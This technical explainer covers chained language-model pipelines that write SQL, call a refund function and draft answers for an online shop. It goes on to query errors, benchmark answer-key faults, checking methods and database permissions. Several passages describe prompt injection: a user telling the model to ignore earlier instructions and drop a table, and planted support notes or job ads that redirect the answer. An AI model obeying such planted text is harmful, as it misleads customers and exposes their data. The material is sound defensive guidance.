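# Chained language models that write database queries, call functions and draft answers: how such pipelines fail and how to contain them

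## How three chained models answer a question from a database

A text-to-SQL assistant is a program that answers questions about a database in ordinary language. Much of the world's business data is stored in relational databases, as tables of rows and columns. SQL is the standard language for working with those tables. A `SELECT` statement reads rows, `UPDATE` changes them, `DELETE` removes them, and `DROP TABLE` removes a whole table. Most people who need answers from a company's data never learned SQL, so companies now give them a chat box and have a language model write the queries.

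Some assistants also act on what they find, for instance by issuing a refund, and developers often divide that work among several model calls. In a pipeline with three calls, a *query model* turns the user's question into SQL, an *action model* writes function calls or program code, and an *answer model* drafts the reply. These may be different models, or one model that the application calls three times with different prompts. Between the calls, ordinary software called the *executor* runs what the models wrote. Only the executor holds the database password and the key to the payment system, while the models receive and return text.

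### One request from start to finish

This section uses the example of an online shop whose database has four tables. `customers` holds names and email addresses. `orders` has one row per order, with its total, and `order_items` has one row for each product line in an order. `support_notes` holds free text, both messages from the shop's contact form and remarks from staff. Customer 5 placed three orders from July to September.

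| Order | Total | Rows in `order_items` | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $40 | 2 | |
| 102 | $60 | 1 | |
| 103 | $60 | 1 | accidental duplicate of 102 |

The customer logs in, asks what they spent in those three months, and asks for their money back for the duplicate. The pipeline should answer $160, which includes the duplicate because the customer has paid for it, and call `refund(order 103, $60)`.

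The application starts by building a prompt for the query model. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual template, which contains the developer's instructions and blanks for the user's question and the schema, a list of the database's tables and columns and how they are linked. The shop's software also adds the customer number from the login session. Some frameworks also put stored data into this prompt. *SQLite example*, in the documentation for LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building on language models, shows how to include a few sample rows from each table to show the model the format. In the shop, that setting would copy the first few support notes into every prompt, whoever wrote them.

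The query model then returns something like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 5
  AND order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task as finding the query *Q* with the highest probability Pr(*Q* | *q*, *S*), given a question *q* and a schema *S*. They count that query as correct only if its result matches the answer that the question implies. The most probable query can be wrong because *S* may list a column called `total` without recording whether it includes shipping, or whether cancelled orders stay in the table. Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL* (2026) likewise says that schemas store data and protect its integrity but do not communicate business rules.

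The sum alone doesn't identify the duplicate, so the query model writes two more queries. One lists the orders with their items, four rows in all, and the other fetches any support notes about those orders, in case staff have already dealt with the problem. The executor sends all three queries to the database under an account, and the database checks only what that account may do. Pedro and colleagues report that assistants often have broad credentials. A carelessly built shop uses one account, with read and write access to all four tables, for every customer who opens the chat. Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its task requires, which for this request means read-only access to customer 5's rows and no others.

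The action model requests the refund through a function call, a short structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of available functions, the model returns a call, the application runs the function and sends back the output, and the model writes a final response or asks for another call. The guide's examples include a refund for a lost order. In the shop, the action model's prompt contains the developer's function definitions, the customer's message and the query results, including the notes. The model returns `refund(order 103, $60)`. The executor passes this to the payment provider with the shop's merchant key, which the customer has never had, and the provider refunds the money.

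The answer model needs no credentials. It receives the question, the query results and the payment provider's confirmation, and drafts two sentences for the customer.

By now the prompts contain text from the developer, the customer, the staff, the payment provider and anyone who ever filled in the contact form. This mixture makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is hard to fix completely. Databases have long had parameterised queries, which prevent the engine from ever reading user input as a command, but language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it processes a stranger's note in the same way as the developer's rules.

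### Why developers split the work, and why some stopped

The usual argument for several calls is that they improve accuracy. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes chaining as trading a slower response for an easier task in each call. The query model's prompt, for example, can include the schema and omit the refund policy. Fixed steps also let the developer add a *gate*, a check between two stages that can stop, correct or send back the first stage's output. Using several calls can also reduce cost. Anthropic suggests sending easy questions to small, cheap models and hard ones to stronger models. By the same logic, the shop can use a small model for the two-sentence reply and the expensive one only for SQL.

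The third reason is permissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern with two kinds of model: a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Splitting a pipeline into three calls does not produce this separation by itself. The shop's action model reads the support notes and then requests a refund, which the pattern rules out. And if the executor runs everything under one account with full access, all three calls have the same permissions.

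The alternative to a chain is a single agent, one model that works in a loop and chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises developers to try one agent first and to split the work only when it cannot do the job reliably. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* reports that the web-hosting company cut its internal text-to-SQL agent from 17 specialised tools to two, one for shell commands and one for SQL. Correct results rose from four out of five to five out of five, and average running time fell from 275 seconds to 77. The test had only five queries and the old version was already a single agent, so the comparison is better evidence about surplus tools than about chains. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, similarly found that overlapping tools confused their agent and that rigid step-by-step instructions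 made its results worse. Their agent also keeps the whole context from step to step, so when a faulty join returns zero rows it can go back and try again. A chain that passes along only the final result of each stage cannot do this, and its errors can accumulate.

Accuracy is probably a weaker reason to split the work between models now that models have improved. Limiting each model's permissions is still as strong a reason as before, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Vercel and OpenAI built their agents for their own employees, but the shop's assistant takes questions from anyone with an account and can pay out money. For the shop, keeping the model that reads strangers' notes away from the refund function is worth a few seconds' delay.

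### From a demo component to commercial data agents

Programs that translate questions into SQL are older than large language models. Dave and colleagues trace them from handwritten rules and templates, through neural networks built for the task, to today's general models. The rules and templates worked in narrow domains but poorly on unfamiliar schemas. Language models made it easy to package all the steps from question to answer in one component. The one in LangChain's *SQLite example* took a database connection, a model and a question. It generated the SQL, ran it and had the model explain the result, with no check between steps. The page also offered a setting for sensitive data that returns the raw query result without sending it to the model.

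LangChain became more cautious about the middle step over time. It moved the component into a package labelled "experimental" and attached a security note. A successor, documented in LangChain's *create_sql_query_chain*, only writes the query and leaves the developer to run it. An older LangChain guide to that successor calls execution "the most dangerous part of creating a SQL chain" and suggests that a person approve each query. More recent documentation describes an agent that reviews its own query, runs it, and corrects it until the database stops reporting errors. The documentation adds that narrow permissions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

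*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data agent" for a system that plans a series of queries, runs code on the results and writes up the findings. It names Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery as commercial platforms with such agents built in. OpenAI's internal agent works on a data platform with more than 3,500 users and 70,000 datasets. The agent avoids the shared-account problem by passing each employee's own permissions through to the database.

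Microsoft recommends using model-generated SQL only for development and exploration. For production data, it recommends its own product, in which the model fills in a restricted request and conventional software builds the query. Although Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, it is right that a team can test a fixed interface but not every query a model might write at run time.

### Error, hostile users and hostile data

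The shop can be harmed without an attacker. In LangChain's *SQLite example*, the sample database has eight employees. Asked how many employees are also customers, the model linked each customer to the employee who serves as their support representative, counted the matches, and reported that "59 employees are also customers." The page prints this answer without comment. The query was valid SQL and the database returned no error, so this is a *silent error*, a query or call that runs cleanly but returns or does the wrong thing. Mistakes can also leak data. Pedro and colleagues describe a legitimate user who asks for their own email address, and a model that writes a query returning everyone's. That is an *overbroad query*, one that reads or changes more than the question needs.

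A hostile user can attack the pipeline through the chat box. In the simplest case that Pedro and colleagues give, a user asks to drop the users table and the model writes `DROP TABLE users`. If the developer has forbidden such commands in the prompt, the attacker can tell the model to ignore the earlier instructions, or imitate the template's format so that the deletion looks like a step already taken. This is *direct* prompt injection, and it succeeded against most of the open-source applications on which Pedro and colleagues tried it. Wang and colleagues point out that even without injection, a series of individually permitted queries can together reveal information that no single query would.

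In *indirect* prompt injection, the hostile text is in the data, and the person asking the question is innocent and may be the victim. In an example from Pedro and colleagues, an attacker posts a job-board advertisement that contains an instruction to answer that no jobs are available. When a job seeker later asks for recent openings, the query correctly retrieves the advertisement, and the model tells the job seeker there are none. In the shop, a stranger could enter order number 103 in the contact form and write that refunds now require customers to confirm their card details at a certain web address. When customer 5 asks about the duplicate, the query results include the note, and the answer model passes the address on in the shop's name.

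A defence against one of these sources may do nothing about another. Tests can estimate how often the models make errors, but a low average failure rate offers little assurance against an attacker, who searches for a phrasing that works and then repeats it. Limiting the executor to customer 5's rows stops a customer who wants other people's email addresses. It doesn't prevent a wrong total or block the planted note, which is attached to customer 5's own order, so the query is allowed to fetch it.

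### Text does little until something runs it

The text `DROP TABLE users` is harmless in a chat window, but it becomes dangerous when the executor sends it to a database under an account that is allowed to drop tables. David C defines the exposure as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model's output can reach. An executor that can refund any order therefore exposes every order, while one that can refund only order 103, once, for at most $60, limits the exposure to $60 even if someone completely fools the model.

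Security guidance for developers follows the same logic. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend systems. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency third and improper output handling last. A single incident in the shop could involve all three if a note alters the function call (prompt injection), the executor runs the call unchecked (improper output handling), and the merchant key allows a refund of any size (excessive agency).

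The reply can cause harm even when no software executes it, because the customer may read a false statement and act on it. It can also be executed, since OWASP warns that a browser may run code in a model's output when it displays the text. Microsoft ranks a confident wrong answer as more dangerous than a deleted table, because someone will notice the missing table and look for a backup, while the wrong figure goes unnoticed. That ranking seems too strong for a shop that has just lost its orders, but wrong answers are harder to detect. If the assistant wrongly tells customer 5 that they spent $200, no permission check has failed and no error appears in the logs.

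## Getting the query right

A query can go wrong in two ways. A *malformed* query breaks the grammar of SQL or names a column that doesn't exist, so the database returns an error message instead of running it. A query with a silent error runs and returns a wrong result, such as the $200 total for customer 5, without any warning.

### Malformed queries and retries

Each brand of database has its own dialect of SQL, and models mix the dialects up. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Agentar-Scale-SQL, one of the most accurate text-to-SQL systems, when it wrote queries for Oracle databases. Asked for the ten best-paid employees, the system ended its query with `LIMIT 10`, which works in MySQL but caused error ORA-00933 in Oracle. Oracle's syntax is `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`. In another query, the system joined first, middle and last names in a single `CONCAT` call, but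 Oracle's version of that function takes only two arguments.

The usual remedy is a retry loop. The executor sends the failed query and the error message back to the query model, which writes a new version, until the database accepts one or the attempts run out. This works well for malformed queries because the error message identifies the problem, often down to the word, and the database's acceptance of the query is a clear test of success.

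A silent error doesn't start the loop. The $200 query runs, and the database returns one row and no error message. The agent in LangChain's newer documentation corrects its query until the database stops reporting errors, so it would stop at $200 on the first attempt.

Retrying can turn a malformed query into a silent error. Suppose the query model invents a column called `net_total`, for the amount after refunds. The database reports that no such column exists, so the model substitutes `total`. The second attempt runs, but its result no longer deducts refunds. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic drift, and their system repairs the syntax in one step and checks the logic in another. On 2,218 test cases for six database systems, it improved accuracy by about 10% over the best earlier methods, though other parts of the system contributed to that gain. As a simpler precaution, the shop can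 treat the repaired query as new and run every later check on it.

### How $160 becomes $200

The customer's request mentions a duplicate order, so the query model might bring in the table of products as well:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.customer_id = 5
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

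A join pairs each row of one table with every matching row of the other. Order 101 has two rows in `order_items`, so it appears twice in the joined table, each time with its full total.

| Order | Row in `order_items` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | first product | $40 |
| 101 | second product | $40 |
| 102 | only product | $60 |
| 103 | only product | $60 |

The column adds up to $200. The join condition is correct and so is the customer filter, and a reviewer who reads quickly would probably approve the query. Since the question needs nothing from `order_items`, the correction is to leave that table out:

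```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
WHERE o.customer_id = 5
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

This returns $160. Keeping the join and writing `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` would wrongly return $100, because it adds each different amount only once and orders 102 and 103 both cost $60. If a question depends on the products, such as the total of all orders that contained coffee, the query can test for coffee with an `EXISTS` condition, which keeps one row per order.

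People make the same mistakes. Researchers test text-to-SQL systems on benchmarks, which are sets of questions, each with a *gold query*, a reference query that a human annotator wrote. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the gold queries of two popular benchmarks and found four in which a join or similar operation had multiplied the rows, as in the shop example. Their audit is also a good catalogue of other silent errors.

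Some gold queries lacked a filter. A database of California schools has a column that separates schools from school districts, but the schema's description labelled it "unuseful", and five gold queries about schools did not filter on it. Other gold queries read the wrong column or table. For six questions about the person who wrote a post on a discussion site, the gold queries looked up everyone who had edited the post. In the shop, the equivalent errors would be counting cancelled orders as spending, or using a product's list price instead of the price paid.

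Date boundaries cause trouble because a date without a time usually means midnight at the start of that day. Four gold queries selected rows between a start date and an end date, so they missed nearly all of the last day. If the shop stores the time of each order, the condition `BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'` omits an order placed at noon on 30 September. The queries above avoid this by selecting everything before 1 October.

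Empty values, which SQL calls `NULL`, follow rules that surprise people. Suppose the shop had a `status` column and filled it in only for cancelled orders. The filter `status <> 'cancelled'` would remove the cancelled orders but discard every other order too, because SQL treats a comparison with `NULL` as unknown and keeps only rows for which the condition is true. Customer 5 would appear to have spent nothing. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained one of the most accurate query models of 2026 and reviewed its remaining failures. Of the failures that were clearly the model's fault, 60% came from omitting a filter that the schema implied, such as one that excludes `NULL` values.

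### Queries that read too much

In the shop, the model can produce an overbroad query by forgetting a single line:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

The query returns the shop's entire turnover for the quarter, which the answer model then presents as customer 5's spending. The customer gets a wrong answer and the shop discloses a business secret. Without the filter, the query that lists orders would disclose other people's purchases, and an `UPDATE` would change everyone's orders. A query can also select too many columns, as when `SELECT *` fetches every customer detail to answer a question about a delivery address.

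To detect such queries, the executor's developer must first define what data a question needs. For the shop this is easy, because no customer needs another customer's rows. A program can parse the query and check that every use of `orders` carries the condition `customer_id = 5`, with the number taken from the login session. It must also check that the condition restricts the whole result, because `WHERE customer_id = 5 OR total > 0` contains the condition but can still return other customers' orders. The table `order_items` has no customer column, so the program must follow the join back to `orders`. To check columns, the program only needs a list of the permitted ones for each table.

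Counting the returned rows is a weaker check because it catches a list of 10,000 orders but misses the turnover query, which returns a single number. A company's internal analyst may legitimately ask for total turnover, so no fixed rule separates overbroad queries from those that correctly answer a broad question. For the shop, detection is only a backup, since the database itself can limit the query to customer 5's rows, as the next section explains.

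### Execution accuracy

The standard measure of a text-to-SQL system is its execution accuracy. The tester runs the generated query and the gold query on the same database and compares the results:

execution accuracy = questions for which the two results match ÷ all questions

This is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because many queries can correctly answer the same question. But evaluators have to define what counts as a match. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, compares results as sets, which ignores row order and repeated rows. Zhu and Choi found this too lenient for questions that ask for a ranking, and they graded those on order as well. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing programs also differ in how they handle extra columns and empty results. If someone asks for a list of customers, either names or ID numbers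 may be a reasonable reply, but most programs accept only the version in the gold query.

A wrong query can return the right result by luck. For a customer whose orders each contain one product, the faulty join in the shop returns the right total. Zhu and Choi found a very similar case, in which the gold query averaged the totals of a customer's orders and the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The results agreed because each of that customer's orders had a single item.

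They also measured how often this happens. During training, they passed the queries that had matched the gold result to VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries would give different results. It found one for 32.8% of them on average, and the share did not fall as the model improved. This suggests that a match on one database is fairly weak evidence that a query is correct. The share of benchmark successes that are false may be different, because the figure comes from one model's training questions and a database that separates two queries may contain data that a real business would never have.

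A single test database may lack the rows that would expose an error in a query. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) identifies duplicates and `NULL` values as conditions that expose errors, and generates test databases that contain them. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses language models to write the test data. One model call selects the relevant tables and columns, and another fills them with rows suited to the question. A third scores the data on six criteria, including whether the links between tables hold, and sends it back for up to three rounds of revision. A generated query counts as correct only if it returns the same result as the gold query on both the original database and the synthetic one.

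Across ten text-to-SQL systems, this stricter test lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points. GPT 5.4 had the largest drop, from 40.0% to 25.9% on 135 difficult questions. A much simpler generator, which wrote the data in one pass without selection or revision, lowered accuracy almost as much on those questions, so having a second database may matter more there than how carefully it is built. On BIRD, however, the full method exposed roughly twice as many errors as the simple one.

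Some of these drops may come from errors in the gold query. If the gold query is wrong and the generated one is right, new data can make their results differ, and the scoring then marks the generated query wrong. *SpotIt* (2025) was motivated by the suspicion that execution accuracy overstates how well text-to-SQL systems perform. It used formal verification to search for databases on which the generated and gold queries return different results. The search found wrong queries that ordinary testing had accepted, but many of the mismatches came from faulty gold queries or ambiguous questions.

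### Benchmark scores in 2026

Three benchmarks give a rough picture of the state of the art. BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Spider 2.0 draws its questions from companies' data systems, which often have more than 1,000 columns, and most entrants are tested on the Spider 2.0-Snow version. LiveSQLBench adds new databases over time so that models can't have seen the answers in training, and it includes commands that change data.

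The BIRD figures below come from Zhu and Choi and from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. The other figures come from the leaderboards on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* and the BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025).

| Benchmark | Top score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, official leaderboard | 82% (August 2026) | people: 92.96% |
| BIRD, 498 questions with corrected gold queries | 93.0% (2026) | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: mid-80s |
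| Spider 2.0-Snow | 90.31% (May 2026) | second and third place: 86.28% and 84.10% |
| LiveSQLBench | 41.60% (spring 2026) | same model without an agent program around it: 39.43% |

Most of the top systems on BIRD's official leaderboard combine several model calls with retries and voting. General-purpose models score lower. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported scores of 80.04% for Google's specialised system, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5-xhigh and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

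On the corrected questions, Zhu and Choi's model reaches the human level without a pipeline. They trained it on 2,500 expert-checked questions, and at test time it writes 16 queries and returns one that agrees with the largest group. The comparison with people is approximate, because the human score comes from BIRD's original test and the model's from the corrected subset, and it applies only to questions like BIRD's. A related model trained on the same questions scored 87% on the corrected BIRD questions but 37% on the part of Spider 2.0 that uses SQLite, a small database engine.

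Opus 4.6 ranked first on LiveSQLBench with 41.60%, compared with about 71% on BIRD. The shop has only four tables, so its questions are probably closer to BIRD's. But LiveSQLBench depends heavily on business rules written in separate documents, and a shop has those too, such as whether spending includes returned goods.

### Errors in the answer keys

These scores are reliable only if the benchmarks' gold queries are correct. Jin and Zhu had a model flag suspicious questions, reviewed each flag by hand, and then searched for similar errors. They found faults in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public gold queries (62.8%), counting errors in the question, the gold query or the accompanying explanation. The most common cause, in about 58% of the faulty examples in each benchmark, was that the annotator had misunderstood the data or the schema.

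Correcting the faults changes the ranking. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and ran 16 systems on the old and new versions. The relative change in score ranged from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Some places would shift by chance in a sample this small, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the change. The systems' ranking on the uncorrected hundred agreed closely with their ranking on the full set of 1,534 (a correlation of 0.85) but only weakly with their ranking on the corrected hundred (0.32).

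The 90.31% score on Spider 2.0-Snow is hard to interpret for the same reason. Jin and Zhu found that in seven of the benchmark's gold queries, the annotator had removed quotation marks from the output, which the question did not require. A system that answered the question as written would be marked wrong. The benchmark's team has also published the gold answers for self-testing, so developers can adjust their systems to match these departures from the questions. The team revised its gold queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy, so the current error rate may be lower than 62.8%.

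Faulty answer keys also affect the models, because many developers train on the same public data. Zhu and Choi found errors in 61% of the BIRD training questions they checked. On the corrected test with ambiguous wording left in, their model scored about 7 percentage points lower after training on the original questions and about 7 points higher after training on the checked ones. One model trained on the uncorrected data removed duplicates properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it, an error similar to the shop's double counting. A team that picks a query model from a public leaderboard should therefore first test it on the team's own questions and include an order with two products in the test.

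### Checks before and after the query runs

A live assistant has no gold query to compare its own with, but it can run several kinds of checks. It makes sense to start with those that take the least compute.

First, a parser uses the grammar of the shop's database to turn the query into a tree of its parts, without running it. This catches missing brackets and `LIMIT` in a dialect that doesn't support it, and shows whether the statement reads data or changes it. Parsing can't detect a wrong meaning, so the $200 query and the turnover query both pass.

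The executor can use the tree to match each table and column name against the schema, which catches invented names such as `net_total`. It can also check the tree for the customer filter, which stops the turnover query. These checks don't catch a real column used with the wrong meaning, so they would have missed the confusion between a post's author and its editors. Better descriptions in the schema are the main remedy for that, because they guide the model before it writes the query.

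The database can also produce an execution plan, usually through a command called `EXPLAIN`. The plan lists the tables the database will read, how it will join them, and roughly how many rows it expects at each step. A join with no condition, which pairs every order with every product line in the shop, produces an enormous estimate. So does a missing customer filter, even when the final result is one number. The same estimate helps to stop queries that would take too long, which a later section covers. It doesn't help with the faulty join, though, because the plan shows about four rows where three would be right, and database estimates are too rough for that difference to stand out. Developers should check which form of the command they use, because PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the query.

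Zhu and Choi used a more expensive check, often called self-consistency. The model writes several queries independently, the executor runs them all, and the most common result becomes the answer. If 11 of 16 queries sum the orders directly and 5 use the join, the answer is $160. Voting helped an already strong model only slightly, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.0% on the corrected BIRD questions with ambiguous wording and from 93.8% to 94.2% on the fully cleaned version. It took sixteen times as many queries, and Zhu and colleagues put the cost at $0.56 per question.

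Voting fails when the attempts share a mistake. All 16 come from the same model reading the same schema, so if the description of `total` is misleading, most of them may be wrong in the same way. The shop can still use the level of agreement when it decides whether to answer, since a result that only 6 of 16 attempts support deserves less trust than one that 15 support.

Running the query on synthetic test data is better suited to catching double counting. SynSQL can't serve as a live check, since it needs a gold query to decide which result is right. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to work without a gold query. A separate model generates a tiny database that fits the schema, and the checker compares the query's result on it with the expected answer to the question. If the database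 has only two or three orders with known prices, a model can work out that answer by reading the data. If one of those orders has two products, the faulty join gives the wrong sum and the checker rejects the query.

If every invented order has only one product, the faulty join passes this check, just as it can pass a benchmark. Synthetic data also can't reveal a business rule that the schema omits. If the shop excludes shipping from spending and neither model has any record of this, they will agree on the wrong figure.

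Alrashed and colleagues tested a second method, the round-trip critique. One model call translates the SQL back into ordinary language, and another compares the translation with the user's question. The turnover query would become something like "the total of all orders from July to September", which plainly differs from "what did I spend?" The fault in the joined query is harder to catch, because it shows only if the translation includes the detail that the query adds an order's total once per product. A looser translation, such as "the total of customer 5's orders", would hide it. In both methods the checking model starts without the query model's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

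A query that has passed review by a model may still be wrong. Alrashed and colleagues' methods flagged 64% of the errors of a leading text-to-SQL system. Zhu and Choi built a reviewer on OpenAI's o3 that could run up to 30 queries per question to look for faults in BIRD's training data. It was right 90.6% of the time when it reported a fault, but it found only 24.5% of the faults. The 64% and 24.5% figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ.

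### Asking the customer, or declining to answer

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading, and checking the SQL can't show which one the customer meant. Customer 5 might want the total with or without the duplicate order. Zhu and Choi examined the answers from their best model that were marked wrong on the corrected BIRD questions, and judged that in 69% of them the model had chosen a valid reading that differed from the annotator's. A live assistant can ask the customer which reading they meant.

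Asking helps only if the model notices the ambiguity and the customer can resolve it. A customer can say whether to include the duplicate, but the developer has to explain once, in the schema's description, whether `orders.total` includes shipping, because the customer can't answer that. Models have also been poor at this kind of exchange. On *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026), a benchmark whose tasks require interaction, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in a conversational setting and 17.00% in an agentic one. GPT-5 is an older model now, but these figures are so far below ordinary text-to-SQL scores that a team shouldn't assume a model that writes good SQL also asks good questions.

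If the doubt remains, the assistant can abstain, which in the shop means telling the customer that it can't work out the figure and passing the question to staff. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 unit, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. If the query is correct with probability *p*, the expected value of answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and answering beats refusing when

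*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 1), the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is nine times as great, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The shop could set a fairly low threshold for a question about past spending and a high one for a query whose result decides a refund. Estimating *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is difficult. The fraction of attempts that agree is a convenient substitute, but it is too high when the attempts make the same mistake.

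Alrashed and colleagues use their checks in this way and let the system abstain when a check rejects the query. Suppose the query model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong. At the 64% detection rate, the checks catch 64 of the wrong queries and the other 36 reach customers. The drawback depends on how many of the 900 correct queries the checks reject by mistake, because the system abstains on those too.

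| Correct queries rejected | Questions refused | Questions answered | Wrong among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 936 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 109 | 891 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 244 | 756 | 4.8% |

In every row the error rate falls from 10% to below 5%. But at a 20% false alarm rate, the shop refuses almost a quarter of all questions, and about three-quarters of those refusals are unnecessary. A detection rate is therefore of little use in judging a product without the false alarm rate, and a team should measure both on its own customers' questions. Rejected queries are worth rechecking anyway, because the test may be wrong. Alrashed and colleagues examined apparent failures on BIRD, Spider and a third benchmark, and found that more than two-thirds were due to errors in the gold answers.

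## Limiting what a generated query may read or change

Some bad queries will pass every check in the previous section. The database can still block them from reading other customers' data or changing anything, however they are written. Whether it does depends first on the account the executor uses to connect.

### Whose permissions the query runs under

In the carelessly built shop, where all customers share one database account, the database has no record of which customer asked a question. Customer 5 has no right to see customer 6's orders, but the executor's account is allowed to read them, so a query for them succeeds.

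Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack in terms of **R**, the set of permitted pairs of users and resources. The attack occurs when (user, resource) ∉ **R** but (agent, resource) ∈ **R**, and the agent uses the resource anyway. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it needs that access for administrative work.

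To prevent this, the executor has to tell the database who is asking. A company can give each employee a database account and run the employee's queries under it, much as OpenAI's internal agent passes on each employee's own permissions. A shop with a million customers would more likely keep one restricted account and attach the customer number to each transaction. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, that looks like this:

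```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '5';
-- the generated query runs here
COMMIT;
```

The customer number must come from the login session. If the query model supplied it, a customer could claim to be customer 6. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) applies the same principle to a commercial property-management system in which many client organisations share MySQL tables. It stops the agent from setting the parameter that identifies the client, and compares this with a defence written into the prompt.

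This arrangement can fail in two ways. Executors usually reuse database connections, so a plain `SET` would leave customer 5's number in place for the next person on that connection. `SET LOCAL` avoids this because it expires with the transaction. PostgreSQL also lets any account change such a setting, even inside a `SELECT`, by calling the function `set_config`, so a generated query could switch the session to customer 6 and then read that customer's orders. The executor therefore has to reject queries that call this function, and accept only one statement at a time so that nobody can add a second `SET`.

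### Read-only accounts, column grants and views

The simplest restriction is to run generated queries through a read-only database account. This blocks `DROP TABLE`, `DELETE` and `UPDATE` completely, and the shop loses no functionality because its query model only needs to look things up. Refunds go through a function call, and a later section covers who should confirm changes. But a read-only account with access to whole tables can still read every customer's email address.

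Databases can also grant access to individual columns:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, order_date, total)
ON orders TO shop_assistant;
```

A query that reads any other column now fails, and so does `SELECT *`, which models often write. Column grants can't distinguish one customer's orders from another's. *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, a guide from the maker of the open-source query checker HeimdaLLM, points out that with grants alone, an administrator would have to block the whole `orders` table to keep customers from accessing each other's rows.

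A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. The shop could define `my_orders` to contain only the rows of the customer in the session setting, and give the assistant access to the view but not to the underlying table. A view can also put business rules into column definitions. The model in the previous section invented a column called `net_total` for the amount after refunds, and a view could supply that column with a definition the developer has checked. However, customers can then ask only about the columns the developer included.

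A more extreme version gives each customer a private copy of their data in a small separate database. Even a destructive query is then harmless to other customers. HeimdaLLM's guide rates this as very secure but says it takes a lot of work to build and maintain, since the copies go out of date and every schema change must be applied to each one.

### Row-level security

With row-level security, the administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query on that table. For the shop, the PostgreSQL commands are:

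```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

When a query reads `orders`, the database keeps only the rows for which the condition in `USING` is true. This applies wherever the table appears, including in joins and subqueries, so the query model doesn't have to add the condition itself. The turnover query from the previous section, in which the model omitted the customer filter, now returns the correct $160. The faulty join still returns $200, because all four joined rows belong to customer 5.

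Row-level security is easy to configure wrongly, and most mistakes produce no error message. These are the common ones in PostgreSQL:

| Mistake | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The executor connects as the owner of the tables | The database skips the policies | Use a separate account, or add `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` |
| The account is a superuser or has the `BYPASSRLS` attribute | The database skips even forced policies | Remove these powers |
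| `order_items` has no policy of its own | Customer 5 can read everyone's order lines | Write a policy for each table |
| An older view reads `orders` with its owner's rights | The view shows everyone's orders | Set the view's `security_invoker` option |
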